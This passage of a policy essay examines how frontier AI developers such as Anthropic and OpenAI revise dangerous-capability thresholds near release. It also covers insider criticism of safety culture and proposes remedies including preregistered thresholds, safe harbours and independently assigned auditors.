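Anthropic revised this threshold on 26 May, according to its list of policy versions, about two weeks before it published the system card. This suggests that it did not grade the model first and then change the definition. Changing a rule before announcing a grade is better than changing it afterwards, but Anthropic was presumably already testing Mythos 5 in late May, so it may have known that the old wording would cause trouble.

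The company said it changed the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". A model that speeds up literature searches might significantly help the well-funded team in that threat model without replacing the specialist the team lacks. Read literally, the old threshold could have covered a lot of ordinary scientific assistance.

Anthropic also seems to have been using the narrower standard already. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, gives the company's reasons for keeping Claude Mythos Preview below CB-2 in April. The model made experiments too complicated and could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to substitute for an expert. No participant in the trial wrote a plan that graders considered both credible and heavily dependent on the model's help. The May revision may therefore have put existing practice into writing, in which case the threshold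 outsiders had been reading was not quite the one Anthropic was applying.

The lower grade probably did little to reduce Anthropic's safeguards. According to gentic.news, Anthropic introduced protective measures for both CB-1 and CB-2, although it had concluded that Mythos 5 met only CB-1. The lower grade mainly let Anthropic avoid announcing that one of its models could replace a leading specialist in creating a new biological weapon. That announcement would have been much more alarming, and false if Anthropic's assessment was right.

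Mowshowitz worries about a threshold that covers only the replacement of experts. For example, a model that let one specialist do the work of three might stay below the new threshold because it would not replace that specialist. It could still make the project feasible for a team that was able to recruit only one.

Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, any leading developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He also expects developers to act cautiously when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. Anthropic's treatment of CB-2 fits both predictions. Mowshowitz would let companies relax their commitments, since otherwise nobody would dare to make strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for doing so when a release is pending, even if honouring the old commitment is expensive and seems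 pointless.

The gentic.news article makes a different criticism, that gaps in measurement make a grade of "not crossed" more likely. A developer that waits for proof that a threshold has been crossed may never get it. The article proposes intermediate warning levels, similar to Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, that would require action on weaker evidence. These would help only if each level triggered a specific response.

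A late change to a threshold is a warning sign but doesn't prove bad faith. Suppose that 30% of new models would cross an existing threshold, and that developers revise the threshold shortly before release in 60% of those cases and 20% of the others. A reader who sees a revision should then raise the estimated chance that the model would have crossed the old threshold from 30% to 56%.

### Have other developers changed their thresholds?

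OpenAI made similar changes when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, so a model can no longer receive a high grade for it. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such an adjustment could make the same grade less demanding, though OpenAI promised to announce any it made.

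Google DeepMind's recent change, by contrast, should bring more models under assessment and mitigation through its Tracked Capability Levels. The company could also use these levels to avoid giving the critical grade to a model with uncertain results, but there is no clear case of it doing so.

The SaferAI study of 12 companies' policies found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so one company's lower standard could lead others to lower theirs. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company may not need to rewrite such a vague threshold to weaken it, because it can reinterpret the words without leaving any record.

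Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and the company had issued four more versions by 8 July. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show what has changed, so outsiders can quickly find a weakened commitment. But five versions in less than five months make it difficult to treat the policy as a promise about the next model.

### Pressure inside the companies

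David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company was not being careful enough. He had overseen the reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length, identifies him as the lead writer of Astra's system card.

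Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than any particular rule. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the necessary care, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. He especially criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards, because he thought it made periodic failures inevitable and that these failures would grow as models became more capable. He wanted developers to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports. As far as he knew, in three and a half years he had never met a colleague who had experience making aircraft or reactors safe.

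OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He said it was also strengthening security, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports his claim that OpenAI holds models back, but it doesn't refute Robinson's criticism that the company relies on finding problems late.

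People who know OpenAI well disagreed about the essay. Joshua Achiam, who works there, called the point about safety engineering "substantial and correct". Another employee, known as roon, defended iterative deployment as a massive success and argued that it may be how the industry learned that further scaling was too dangerous. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, regretted helping to spread the idea. He still thinks companies should learn from real use, but objects when they release products with known flaws and learn nothing new from it.

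Robinson's testimony is more relevant to the quality of the evidence than to misconduct. In the passages that Mint and Mowshowitz quote, he does not accuse OpenAI of changing a grade or hiding a test result. But a company that hurries from one launch to the next has less time to investigate an inconclusive result, and Apollo had only three days to test Astra. OpenAI can report such a test honestly in the system card and still leave the important question open.

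Staff at Anthropic have also described pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he gave no specific reason but wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". In November, *Frontier AI employees alarmed* (Morales, 2026) covered a report that employees considered unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic too powerful to release. They feared that executives were out of touch with the risks and would choose profit over safety.

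Resignations give a selective picture. Satisfied employees rarely publish essays about their satisfaction, and worried ones may stay silent to protect their jobs or shares. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he said that he alone decided to speak. His account is still valuable because he knew how OpenAI produced its safety reports and had helped write the rules he was criticising.

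Other employees may hesitate to follow him. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the same time, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. The company may have had good grounds, but a researcher with doubts about a grade might now be less willing to discuss them with outsiders. This is a reason to give staff a protected way to do so.

### Remedies

Robinson thinks stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the companies. The simplest is a fixed publication date, which would stop a developer from holding back a report until the news improves. Anthropic's window of three to six months between risk reports would still let it delay bad news for three months. With a fixed date, outsiders would know at once if a report was late, although a report published on time could still be vague.

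Preregistered thresholds would make it harder to choose a convenient standard after seeing the results. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found encouraging evidence from large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register that outcome in advance. The difference is very large, though other changes in medicine could explain part of it.

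Anthropic's objection to prespecified tests is reasonable, because AI tests become outdated much faster than measures of heart disease. A developer could still improve its thresholds but apply each change only to models it has not yet begun to test. Under that rule, Anthropic would probably have had to grade Mythos 5 against the older version of CB-2. If it thought the result was misleading, it could have published its reasons next to the grade, and the public would have seen a possible false alarm and an argument against it instead of a new definition.

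A safe harbour, which protects people from punishment for what they report, would reduce a developer's losses from finding a problem. NASA has run such a system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that reports a dangerous test result or a failed safeguard. In the earlier example, if a bad score led to a loss of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the expected loss from testing would fall from 0.06 to 0.015. The rule should not excuse the developer from fixing the problem or compensating victims, or companies could use disclosure to escape responsibility.

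Outside audits are the most direct remedy for a biased grade, but the policies of seven of the 12 companies in the SaferAI study scored zero even on involving internal auditors. Jackson and colleagues also call for independent evaluation, combined with different levels of disclosure for different audiences.

Who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, plants hired their own auditors, who regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully,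 and the plants reduced their pollution.

Under Illinois's SB 315, developers hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system. AI evaluators may care more about their reputations than the Gujarat auditors did, and METR has published criticism of companies that gave it access. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, especially when the evidence is too ambiguous for anyone to prove the verdict wrong. A public body could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on all large developers.
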